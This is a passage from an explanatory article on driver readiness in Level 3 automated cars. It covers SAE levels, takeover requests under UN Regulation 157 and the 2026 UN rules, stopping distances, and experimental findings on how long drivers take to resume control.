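# Driver readiness in conditionally automated cars: takeover requests, wakefulness, driving skill and deference to the system

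## What conditional automation asks of the driver

In conditional driving automation, a car drives itself within set limits, and the person in the driver's seat may attend to something else but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016, classifies it as Level 3 of six levels. It falls between the driver assistance common in new cars, which requires the driver to watch the road the whole time, and driverless taxis, which need no driver.

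Suppose a driver meets slow, dense traffic on a motorway. She switches the system on, takes her hands off the wheel and reads a report on her tablet. The car keeps to its lane, holds its distance and brakes when another car cuts in. Twenty minutes later, emergency crews ahead are directing traffic off at an exit after a serious crash. The system cannot deal with that, so it sounds a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume driving. The car keeps driving for some seconds more, and in that time she has to put the tablet down, look up, work out where the crews are sending people and who is beside her, and steer for the exit. SAE International gives much the same crash scene as an example of a Level 3 handover.

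### The levels and the driver's role

SAE International classifies driving automation by whether the driver or the system performs each part of the driving task. These parts are moving the car, watching the road and responding to events, and taking over when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle (the fallback).

| Level | Steering, braking, accelerating | Watching and responding | Fallback |
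|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (the system either steers or controls speed) | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a typical driver could drive | System | System |

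A Level 2 car can steer and keep its distance for long stretches, but the driver must supervise it throughout because there are events it cannot recognise. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, so the driver may look away. The driver must still be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 3 system may be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself in some circumstances, for instance where there is an empty hard shoulder, but it cannot guarantee this. A Level 4 system must do so even if the motorway ends and the user sleeps through the alert. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so the driver's duties may change when the same vehicle offers Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next.

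An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and visible lane markings. A Level 3 system has to detect the limits of that domain itself, and they are not always sharp. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs clear lane lines. Where the lines are worn for a short stretch, the system uses other means, such as a digital map or the car in front. When they disappear for longer, it issues a takeover request. The two stretches may look alike to the person in the driver's seat until the request sounds.

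A conditionally automated (Level 3) car directs its takeover requests to a fallback-ready user, someone who is qualified and able to drive and is receptive to both those requests and evident vehicle failures. Being receptive requires less attention than monitoring. People notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without monitoring either one, and the driver must be open to a takeover request in the same way. Responding to evident failures requires somewhat more, since they may occur without an alarm. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the driver has to feel it and act, but she isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

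J3016 defines a person's role by what the system's design expects of them, whatever they are actually doing. A driver who has improperly fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is therefore still its fallback-ready user, although she is no longer receptive to anything. The level expresses the manufacturer's intention, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Calling a car Level 3 thus assumes that a capable person is in the seat. Driver readiness is the driver's actual ability at a given moment to take over in time and drive safely, and only evidence about people can show whether a driver has it.

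In an interview on the revised text in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the standard's drafters argued that handing over the driving makes no sense in a situation critical for both safety and time. The car has to manage the emergency first and then call the driver, either to drive on or to get the vehicle off the road. On this reading, the system has to deal with a car that cuts in, while the driver takes over for a closed carriageway. This contradicts the common picture of the handover, in which the driver is called on to handle the emergency.

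### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers describe automation's effect on a driver's attention with a term from control engineering, the "loop" of sensing and responding that keeps a system on course. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent on aircraft control. Their working group had sixteen members from universities, research institutes, government and carmakers in Europe, North America and Japan, who at the outset disagreed about what the loop was. Some authors had used the phrase for drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel, and others for drivers who had stopped paying attention to the road.

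Merat and colleagues' definition combines physical control and monitoring. A driver is *in the loop* when she physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation, and *on the loop* when the car steers and brakes but she still monitors. She is *out of the loop* whenever she is not monitoring, even if she is controlling the car herself, as when she daydreams in an ordinary car. They treat these states as regions of a continuum. Monitoring requires situation awareness, a current grasp of the surrounding traffic, what it means and what is about to happen, rather than just looking at the road.

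Giving up the wheel weakens that grasp because the tasks involved in driving support one another. These tasks are nested and run on different timescales: adjusting steering and speed from moment to moment, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and finding the route over minutes or hours. In manual driving, a driver has to keep sampling the road near and far to hold the lane, and she feels the car's response through her hands and body. Steering therefore gives her much of the information she needs for the next manoeuvre. A Level 3 system takes over both of the faster tasks, which removes her reason to keep looking at the road.

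In these terms, a Level 2 driver should be on the loop, while a Level 3 driver is out of the loop by design. Merat and colleagues suggested that in practice drivers may have to stay on the loop to remain receptive to a takeover request. They left open whether drivers can move safely from out of the loop to in the loop without first monitoring for a time. If they can't, the permission to look away, which is the attraction of Level 3, is in doubt.

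Being out of the loop is also hard to measure. Researchers often infer this state from drivers braking later or steering less well than manual drivers, but a driver might equally brake late because their foot was far from the pedal. Merat and colleagues wanted to separate the state from its consequences, so they insisted on independent evidence of monitoring, mostly from eye-tracking. Eye-tracking is also limited, since drivers can look at the road without thinking about it.

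### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that people will do badly in this role comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerned chemical plants and flight decks. It starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the hardest cases, which the designer could not work out how to automate, despite not being trusted with the easy ones.

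Automation also erodes the skills needed to handle those cases. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings about its target. After monitoring for long enough, an expert may behave like a novice, and will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither.

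Knowledge also declines without use. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need a picture of the process's current state, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so an operator who must act at once has minimal information to act on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant.

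On monitoring, she drew on vigilance studies from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody must then notice when the alarm is not working. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

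Conditional automation is consistent with Bainbridge's point about vigilance, because it releases the driver from watching and relies on an alarm. It does not fully answer her next question, who notices if the alarm fails, because the system that must detect its own limits also issues the takeover request. The driver has far less time than a plant operator to understand the current situation, seconds rather than a quarter of an hour, but is better off for practice. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and owners of Level 3 cars do something similar whenever they drive to and from the motorway. However, this gives them practice only at ordinary driving, and the request may come in unusual conditions.

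Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and has little downside. Cars also differ from aircraft in flight in that they can stop easily, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. The drafters' rule that a Level 3 car must handle its own emergencies amounts to the same view.

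Her paper was an argument supported by a few studies from other industries, and it can be read one-sidedly, as if the human were only ever the weak part. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes that view. It defends variability in human performance as an asset without which few of the specialists' own remedies would work, although specialists tend to treat it as a liability to remove or control. The crash scene partly supports this, since the system calls on a person because a person can interpret a police officer's wave. Yet the driver can improvise only with some grasp of the surrounding traffic, which she does not have after twenty minutes with a tablet.

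The driver of a conditionally automated car has to do four things. She must respond to a takeover request in time and drive well afterwards. She must stay awake through long stretches with nothing to do, because a sleeping driver is not receptive. J3016 requires someone "able to operate the vehicle", so she must also keep her driving skill even as the car does more of the driving. Finally, she must judge when to leave an unusual situation to the car, because a Level 3 system disengages immediately when its user wants control, whereas a Level 4 system may delay. If she looks up to find the car braking hard for no reason she can see, she can override it, but doing so may be a mistake. Leaving the response to the system when one could intervene is deference. It is in tension with the first demand, because a habit of seizing the wheel quickly helps when the car requests a takeover but can do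 harm when it has not.

### How researchers study the handover

Most of the evidence on these demands comes from staged handovers, in part because manufacturers have put few Level 3 cars on the road. Many experiments use a driving simulator, where every participant can meet the same broken-down lorry at the same moment and crash into it safely. This makes simulators good for comparisons, such as whether people who were reading respond later than people who were watching the road. They are less reliable for absolute values, because the participant is in no danger and a simulator reproduces the forces of braking and swerving imperfectly or not at all. A driver who responds in three seconds in a simulator may be faster or slower on a motorway.

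Test-track studies use a real car and expose the driver to real forces, with soft dummies as obstacles. However, they lack surrounding traffic, which is much of what a driver has to take in when resuming control, and participants know that the events are planned. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human driver plays the part of the automation, so researchers can watch people read or doze in real traffic in a car that cannot drive itself. Because the hidden driver has to keep everyone safe, researchers cannot stage a serious hazard on a public road. Participants are also responding to a person's driving style, and their trust in it may not carry over to a machine.

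Road studies of cars already on sale come closest to ordinary use. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed twelve drivers using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire for about 40 minutes each. The car displayed a warning after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel, and eleven of the twelve drivers received at least one. Drivers did not respond to seven of the 20 warnings until a tone sounded 15 seconds later. One driver put their hands back on the wheel after 77 seconds, and only because a safety driver in the passenger seat told them to. Four drivers were at some point mistaken about which mode the car was in.

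The method's strength is that nobody had scripted those lapses. However, the safety driver could prompt the participants or press an emergency stop, and the footage came from an experiment in which they gave up and resumed control on cue. Banks and colleagues put hands-free driving at 21.75 minutes in roughly eight hours, which equals 20 periods of 60 seconds plus seven of 15 seconds. The figure is so a minimum, because it leaves out every hands-free spell too short to trigger a warning. The drivers also had a duty to supervise, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people who are allowed to look away.

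Most of this work has two weaknesses. Participants generally suspect that something will happen, and after the first takeover request they know it, which probably makes them quicker to respond than drivers on a routine commute. Sessions are also short. An hour in a simulator can bore drivers but is too short to reproduce the trust that builds up over a year of faultless journeys, or a year's loss of practice. For this reason, Merat and colleagues called for evidence from real roads and on longer-term changes in behaviour.

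Small experiments cannot rule out fairly high failure rates. If all *n* participants take over successfully, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 40 participants, *p* is about 7 per cent. Bringing it down to 1 per cent takes about 300 participants with no failures, and even 1 per cent would mean a great many failed handovers across a fleet of cars in daily use. A laboratory can therefore show that one condition is worse than another with far fewer participants than it would need to show that either is safe enough. Evidence that they are safe enough has to come from the road, and *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) found that little was yet known about how safely Level 3 systems perform there or what part they play in collisions.

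## The takeover request and what follows it

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out when a car must issue a takeover request, what the car does while it waits and what happens if nobody responds. It calls the request a "transition demand". The regulation covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which are Level 3 systems that do all the driving on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. Countries that apply the regulation approve a type of vehicle only if its manufacturer can show that it complies.

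The first version of UN R157 took effect in January 2021 and capped the speed at 60 km/h, which limited motorway use to slow traffic. The 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the cap to 130 km/h and let the car change lanes. Countries must keep accepting older approvals under the 2021 text until September 2027. The 01 series is the last entry in GlobalAutoRegs' amendment history, *UN R157*. Details may have changed since, because the UN's vehicle forum amended roughly 90 existing regulations in June 2026 to keep them applicable to automated vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

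### What sets off a request

The system has to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, and the manufacturer has to declare these types of situation when applying for approval. The regulation separates events on the road by whether the system has advance information about them, because that determines how much warning it can give.

A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event if the driver does nothing. An unplanned event is one that the designers expect to happen sooner or later but that the system doesn't know about in advance. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The police crews waving traffic off at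 an exit would also be an unplanned event. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects such an event. It must also issue one immediately if a failure stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

The system must also issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles her belt, presses the brake or accelerator beyond a threshold, or switches on an indicator. It must issue one too if its sensors show that she is no longer available to drive, or after a collision that requires a response under traffic law.

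The same alarm may therefore mean roadworks ahead or an unfastened seat belt. The regulation requires the car to display an instruction to take the wheel and to signal any failure, but not to explain what has happened on the road, so a driver who looks up from her tablet may have to work that out herself.

An on-board recorder must log each takeover request and its cause, each deactivation, and each minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop that follows an unanswered request. The recorded times need only be accurate to within a second either way, so investigators could tell from the log that a driver ignored a request, but not whether she responded in two seconds or three.

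### From the request to the stop

When the request starts, the system keeps driving. It may slow the car but must not stop it unless the situation requires a stop, such as when something blocks the lane. It should not begin an ordinary lane change during which it is due to issue a request, so the driver should not find the car between lanes when the request comes.

The system must escalate the request within four seconds, and the stronger warning continues until the request ends. If the driver still does not take over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. The regulation sets no maximum, so a manufacturer may design the system to wait longer. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

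The driver can end the request by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that she is attentive. She then gets the whole driving task back. The regulation forbids the car to switch automatically to a driver assistance mode that keeps steering or holding its distance, although it may fade out some corrective steering while she gets used to the wheel. Emergency braking and stability control stay on. The ban removes one source of confusion about which mode the car is in, a confusion some drivers experienced in the Autopilot study by Banks and colleagues. But it also means that a driver who has done nothing for twenty minutes must immediately control both steering and speed.

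Severe failures are an exception to the ten-second minimum. The system may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately if the car loses its power supply, its brakes fail, a tyre suddenly loses pressure, or an essential component of the system, such as a control unit, fails. The loss of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else makes driving unsafe at the same time. The manufacturer has to declare which failures lead to an immediate stop. After such a failure, the system may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still try to make a safe handover possible. Under J3016, the driver is expected to feel a burst tyre and act, but Regulation 157 lets the car start stopping without her, which is a useful safeguard if she is slow to notice.

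### How far the car travels

The distances follow from the speed *v* and the braking rate *a*. The car covers *vt* metres in *t* seconds at constant speed, then takes *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in 10 seconds and then needs another 9 seconds and 163 m to stop. At 60 km/h, it covers 167 m in 10 seconds and then needs another 4.2 seconds and 35 m to stop.

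| Stage | Time since request | Distance at 130 km/h | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request begins | 0 s | 0 m | 0 m |
| Latest escalation | 4 s | 144 m | 67 m |
| Earliest minimum risk manoeuvre | 10 s | 361 m | 167 m |
| Standstill | 19 s at 130 km/h, 14.2 s at 60 km/h | 524 m | 201 m |

These figures assume that the car holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at a steady 4 m/s². Slowing earlier greatly shortens the total distance. If the system braked lightly from 130 to 80 km/h over the ten seconds, the car would cover about 292 m in that time and stop in another 62 m, or about 353 m in all. If the car instead held 130 km/h for the ten seconds and then braked at only 2 m/s², it would need another 326 m to stop, twice the distance needed at 4 m/s².

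For a planned event, the request has to begin at least this total distance ahead. A car that stays at 130 km/h must issue the request at least 524 m before the exit. This is easy to arrange because a map gives the exit's position long in advance.

To qualify for 130 km/h, however, a system must be able to detect objects only as far as 150 m ahead. If it first detects a stationary lorry at that distance, the car would reach it in just over four seconds, less than half of the ten seconds, so the driver cannot be the safeguard. The regulation instead requires the system to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it may operate. The regulation's detection ranges assume braking at 5 m/s², which stops a car from 130 km/h in about 130 m and leaves about 20 m to spare, or half a second's travel. The requirement to stop without the driver matches the J3016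 drafter's view of who should handle an emergency.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the regulation requires the system to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, except in a severe failure. It does not guarantee that the road will be clear for those ten seconds, though better sensors, maps or reports from other vehicles can give earlier warning of roadworks and bad weather. Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how fast people respond and how well they then drive.

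### Stopping in lane

Regulation 157 goes further than J3016 by requiring a Level 3 car to stop if the driver never responds. The car must stop wherever doing so reduces the risk most in the circumstances. This may be the hard shoulder, an emergency refuge, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in.

Systems approved for 60 km/h or less need not be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so they may have only the last option. Systems approved for higher speeds must be able to change lanes, but should do so only when that lowers the risk, there is room, and no failure prevents it. A blocked shoulder, heavy traffic or a broken rear sensor could therefore force the car to stop where it is.

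Before changing lanes in a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system normally waits three seconds while the hazard lights warn other drivers. During that time it may adjust the car's speed to the next lane. It may start sooner if the hard shoulder is about to end, if a failure makes waiting dangerous or if the change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. The system should aim not to make an approaching car brake harder than 3.7 m/s², whereas the strict limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s². If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop across the line.

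A stop in lane protects mainly against hazards ahead. Without it, a car with an unresponsive driver would continue into conditions its system cannot handle, perhaps without lane markings or with a failing component. Slowing makes any remaining collision less severe, and once the car has stopped it cannot run into anything. The stop also gives the driver more time to take over, either while the car is slowing or after it has stopped.

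The stop exposes the car to being hit from behind. The risk is small in a queue, where the traffic behind is slow and its drivers expect to stop, but greater on a fast, open road, where they don't. Suppose both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, with the second car two seconds (72 m) behind, and its driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake when the automated car begins to slow at 4 m/s². The second car hits it six seconds later, travelling 87 km/h faster. The system must switch on the hazard lights at the start of the manoeuvre, which makes such a collision less likely, but they work only if someone behind is looking. The danger continues for as long as the car is stationary, and anyone who gets out to look for the problem is also at risk.

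When the manoeuvre ends, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver must restart the engine before she can reactivate the system. A driver who merely missed the alarm can quickly resume driving, but one who has fallen ill cannot, and the rules for the manoeuvre do not require the car to call for help.

The minimum risk manoeuvre is thus a real backstop, but a manufacturer could not reasonably treat it as equivalent to a successful handover. A car that stops from 130 km/h in a live lane may avoid a danger ahead, but it may also be hit from behind. The rules partly address this by requiring systems that operate above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes. How often such stops would happen depends on how reliably drivers respond to the takeover request, which depends first on whether they notice it.

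### Designing the request

The takeover request must reach a driver whose eyes, hands and thoughts are elsewhere. A driver who is reading is likely to miss a light on the dashboard. Sound reaches her wherever she is looking, unless she is wearing headphones, playing loud music or hard of hearing. Vibration works regardless of noise, but she must be touching the part that vibrates. This is usually the seat or the belt, since her hands are probably off the wheel. Everyone in the car feels a short jab of the brakes.

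Regulation 157 requires the request to combine a visual signal with sound, vibration or both from the start. Within four seconds, the request must include a haptic signal, one the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. The display must show hands on a steering wheel, with or without text, and must change when the minimum risk manoeuvre begins; the regulation gives flashing red as an example. A separate indicator near the driver's line of sight shows that the system is active, and it must change colour or begin to blink when the request starts. The blinking must be slow enough not to alarm the driver unduly. A startled driver may grab the wheel quickly without taking over safely.

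The car must also suspend whatever the driver is watching or doing on its built-in screens as soon as the request begins. This removes the distraction and helps alert the driver, because a film going blank is easy to notice. The rule does not cover a driver's own tablet or a paper book. Manufacturers therefore have a safety reason to steer drivers towards built-in entertainment, although they cannot stop anyone from bringing a phone.

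All of this describes a single request that grows stronger. When a handover is predictable well in advance, the system can instead make the request in stages. At 130 km/h, a notice 2 km before an exit gives the driver 55 seconds, so she can finish her message, put the tablet away and look around before she has to act. Regulation 157 does not provide for such a notice. Its main text has one request, one latest time for escalation and one earliest time for the stop.

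*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested staged requests in a driving simulator with 32 participants, who had to resume driving because the car was approaching a motorway exit. The experiment compared a single request with one that had three stages (information, warning and command), and varied whether the messages came as speech, moving graphics or both. With the staged request, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over sooner and needed less time to prepare. They also understood the situation better before taking over, trusted the system more and reported less mental workload. The benefits were greatest among women and among drivers who did not begin to take over until the command stage.

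The finding about late starters is the most useful, because a lone alarm leaves them the least time. It suggests that the earlier messages helped even when drivers appeared to ignore them, perhaps because they had already begun to take in the road. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main comparison, because participants' own behaviour determined whether they were early or late starters, and dividing 32 people by sex or response style leaves small groups. Greater trust can be helpful, but it may also make drivers feel less need to check the road.

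The result applies to scheduled handovers, not to emergencies such as a load falling from a lorry, where a minute's notice is impossible. A driver used to staged requests might even respond less well to an abrupt one, because she has learned that the first message needs no action. An experiment on motorway exits cannot show whether this happens. A sensible design would make the two kinds of request unmistakably different, with a calm notice for an exit and an immediate command for an emergency.

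### The 2026 rules for automated driving in general

Regulation 157 covers one type of system on one type of road. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two broader texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. It needed two because it works under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, develop common rules that each country then writes into its own law.

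Both texts replace most fixed tests with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or assessor then reviews the case. The draft global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer therefore has to justify how long it gives drivers to take over. A late amendment to the draft did include the familiar figure of 4 m/s², in an annex table that pairs braking at that rate with an automatic fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

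The new texts also call the handover a "deactivation procedure", which either the system or the user may initiate, and the automatic stop a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The central test for the handover is whether the user is "suitably engaged". One criterion is that she is looking at the area relevant to driving, and the adopted wording apparently also requires contact with the steering wheel. Tapping a button should therefore not be enough to satisfy a takeover request.

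Much of the rest is less definite. In the autumn of 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, submitted change requests on the handover (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Several would add to the new texts requirements that are already in Regulation 157.

| Subject | Regulation 157 | Change requested to Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 |
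|---|---|---|
| Signals | Visual, plus sound or vibration | The same combination, until the handover ends |
| Escalation | Within 4 seconds | If the user does not re-engage within an expected time |
| Activities on the car's own equipment | Suspended on request | Suspended when the handover begins |
| No adequate response | Automatic stop, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request | Automatic fallback once the time available has run out |
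| Advance notice | No provision | Allowed, without counting as the start of the handover |

These proposals would be unnecessary if the rules were already plain, so they suggest that the adopted texts do not clearly require an escalating warning, the suspension of films and games, or an automatic fallback when too little time remains for a handover. They do not prove this, and some are labelled clarifications. The sponsors describe the automatic fallback as a way to avoid handing the car to someone who is unprepared and cannot take over safely.

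Their request on advance notice also addresses a problem for staged designs. The adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. If an early notice counted as the beginning, it could start the countdown and, under the proposed rule on suspending activities, blank the driver's screen a minute before she had to do anything. Manufacturers would then have a reason to leave the notice out. Treating the notice as separate from the handover lets them prepare the driver gradually and apply the firm requirements only when she must respond.

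The sponsors also want control to pass gradually. The system would reduce its own steering and braking as the driver took over, and could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. The driver would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Regulation 157 mostly treats the transfer as happening all at once, with the option of fading out corrective steering afterwards. A gradual transfer would give some protection to a driver who grabbed the wheel before understanding the traffic, but it would need careful design to keep it clear who was driving.

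There are good reasons to leave the timings to a safety case. A driver leaving the motorway at a known exit and one meeting sudden fog need different amounts of time, and a single figure can encourage manufacturers to do no more than the minimum. But the benchmark of a competent and careful driver is hard to apply to a handover, because such a driver does not hand control to someone who has been watching a film. Without a common minimum, assessors could accept quite different timings from different manufacturers, and people who change cars would have to learn each car's timing. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the United Kingdom has also identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

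Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at about the end of January 2027 at the earliest. This is later than UN News suggested in June, when it reported that the rules should take effect in roughly a month. The regulation will not bind a country that has objected or given notice that it does not intend to apply it.

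Global Technical Regulation 26 has no equivalent date for drivers or carmakers. The forum's vote established the regulation, but each country must then begin its own process to adopt all or part of it, as NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum and give its reasons. Countries can also add to the regulation. In January, China's representative told the forum's working party that China's own regulation built on the draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

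The forum plans to adopt guidance in March 2027 on interpreting both texts. Amendments may take much longer, because the group that will consider them has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Manufacturers could therefore get approvals under Regulation 185 well before the forum decides whether to require an escalating warning.

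## Takeover time and the time budget

Takeover time is the time from the request (or from the critical event, if there is no request) to the driver's first deliberate control input. The time budget is the time from the request to the point at which she must be in control to avoid harm. Regulation 157 makes the car wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins an automatic stop, but only experiments can show how much of that time drivers use. Even the group averages in these experiments range from under one second to almost twenty.

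### Where the measurement starts and stops

Before she can steer for the exit, the driver with the tablet has to notice the sound, look up, get her hands and feet back to the controls, understand the situation and decide what to do. These stages overlap, since she may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which moving the arms from a task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request, especially when the arms had far to go.

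The measured takeover time depends on which of the driver's actions marks its end. In experiments with time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds, Gold and Bengler recorded a first look at the road after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds and hands on the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. Deliberate steering or braking typically comes a second or so later. Measuring to hands on the wheel could therefore give a much shorter takeover time than measuring to steering or braking, even for the same behaviour.

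Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers end takeover time at different points. The usual definition ends it at "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean physical readiness, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press, and others take to mean the first conscious input. Liang and colleagues chose the second reading, partly because the time to physical readiness changes little from one scenario to another. Getting physically ready may be largely reflex, so the time it takes is a poor measure of how hard a particular takeover is.

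Researchers also need a threshold for conscious input, because a driver who has just gripped the wheel will move it slightly without meaning to. Many count an input as conscious when the steering wheel angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal is pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. Others use the acceleration of the steering wheel, and some report no exact criterion. Regulation 157 uses a different end point, since an attentive driver can end the request just by taking hold of the wheel.

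The starting point for measuring takeover time can also be ambiguous. In one experiment, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request sounded, so drivers could respond to either. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 publications with this kind of problem from their analysis.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, ran the experiment behind the most widely used time budget. They put 32 BMW employees, aged 19 to 57, in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, and told them that the system was flawless and that they need not monitor it unless it issued a request. Participants did a visual search task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash,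 and the request sounded at the same moment. Half the participants were then 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7 seconds away. A separate group drove the same road manually, with no warning sound.

Each participant encountered the crash only once, so practice with it could not speed up their response. Gold and colleagues analysed data from 28 of the 32 drivers, excluding the other four because eye-tracking showed that they had paid unusual attention to the scene.

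With a 5-second budget, the drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With 7 seconds, these times rose to 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. The mean time to the first input of either kind was 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one, according to the table in Liang and colleagues' review. The drivers thus used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting, which left about 1.2 for the manoeuvre. Faster responses were generally worse, and three drivers in the 5-second group unnecessarily came to a full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

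Gold and colleagues did not show that 7 seconds was enough, though it has since become a common budget in experiments with distracted drivers. With 7 seconds, drivers coming out of automation braked and swerved about three times as hard as those who had been driving manually, and only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The 7-second group had only 13 usable participants. Even if all 13 had taken over perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 21 per cent, by the same calculation that gave 7 per cent for 40 participants.

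### When nothing is urgent

Most handovers need not be emergencies, since drivers also have to take over when they leave a motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found little research on such routine handovers, so they asked 26 drivers to resume control in a simulator when nothing was wrong. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they were aged 20 to 52, drove at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

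Drivers who were reading responded more slowly than those who were monitoring, and their response times varied more. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median takeover took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on how engaged the driver was in another task.

The longest times may overstate how long a driver needs, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to hurry. Someone who finishes a paragraph and folds the newspaper before taking over might respond in three seconds if a lorry were blocking the lane. But The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reported that the requests came at random intervals of only 30 to 45 seconds, so participants must have been expecting them. A driver who has had no request for an hour might be even slower.

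Eriksson and Stanton warned against setting the lead time for routine handovers from experiments on critical ones. They also said designers should plan for the range of takeover times and not just the average, as reported in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). This second recommendation applies to emergencies as well, because a car that gives the average driver just enough time gives roughly half of all drivers too little.

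### What 129 studies found together

Experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one group took two seconds to take over and another took four. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, that reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. They analysed these averages in three ways.

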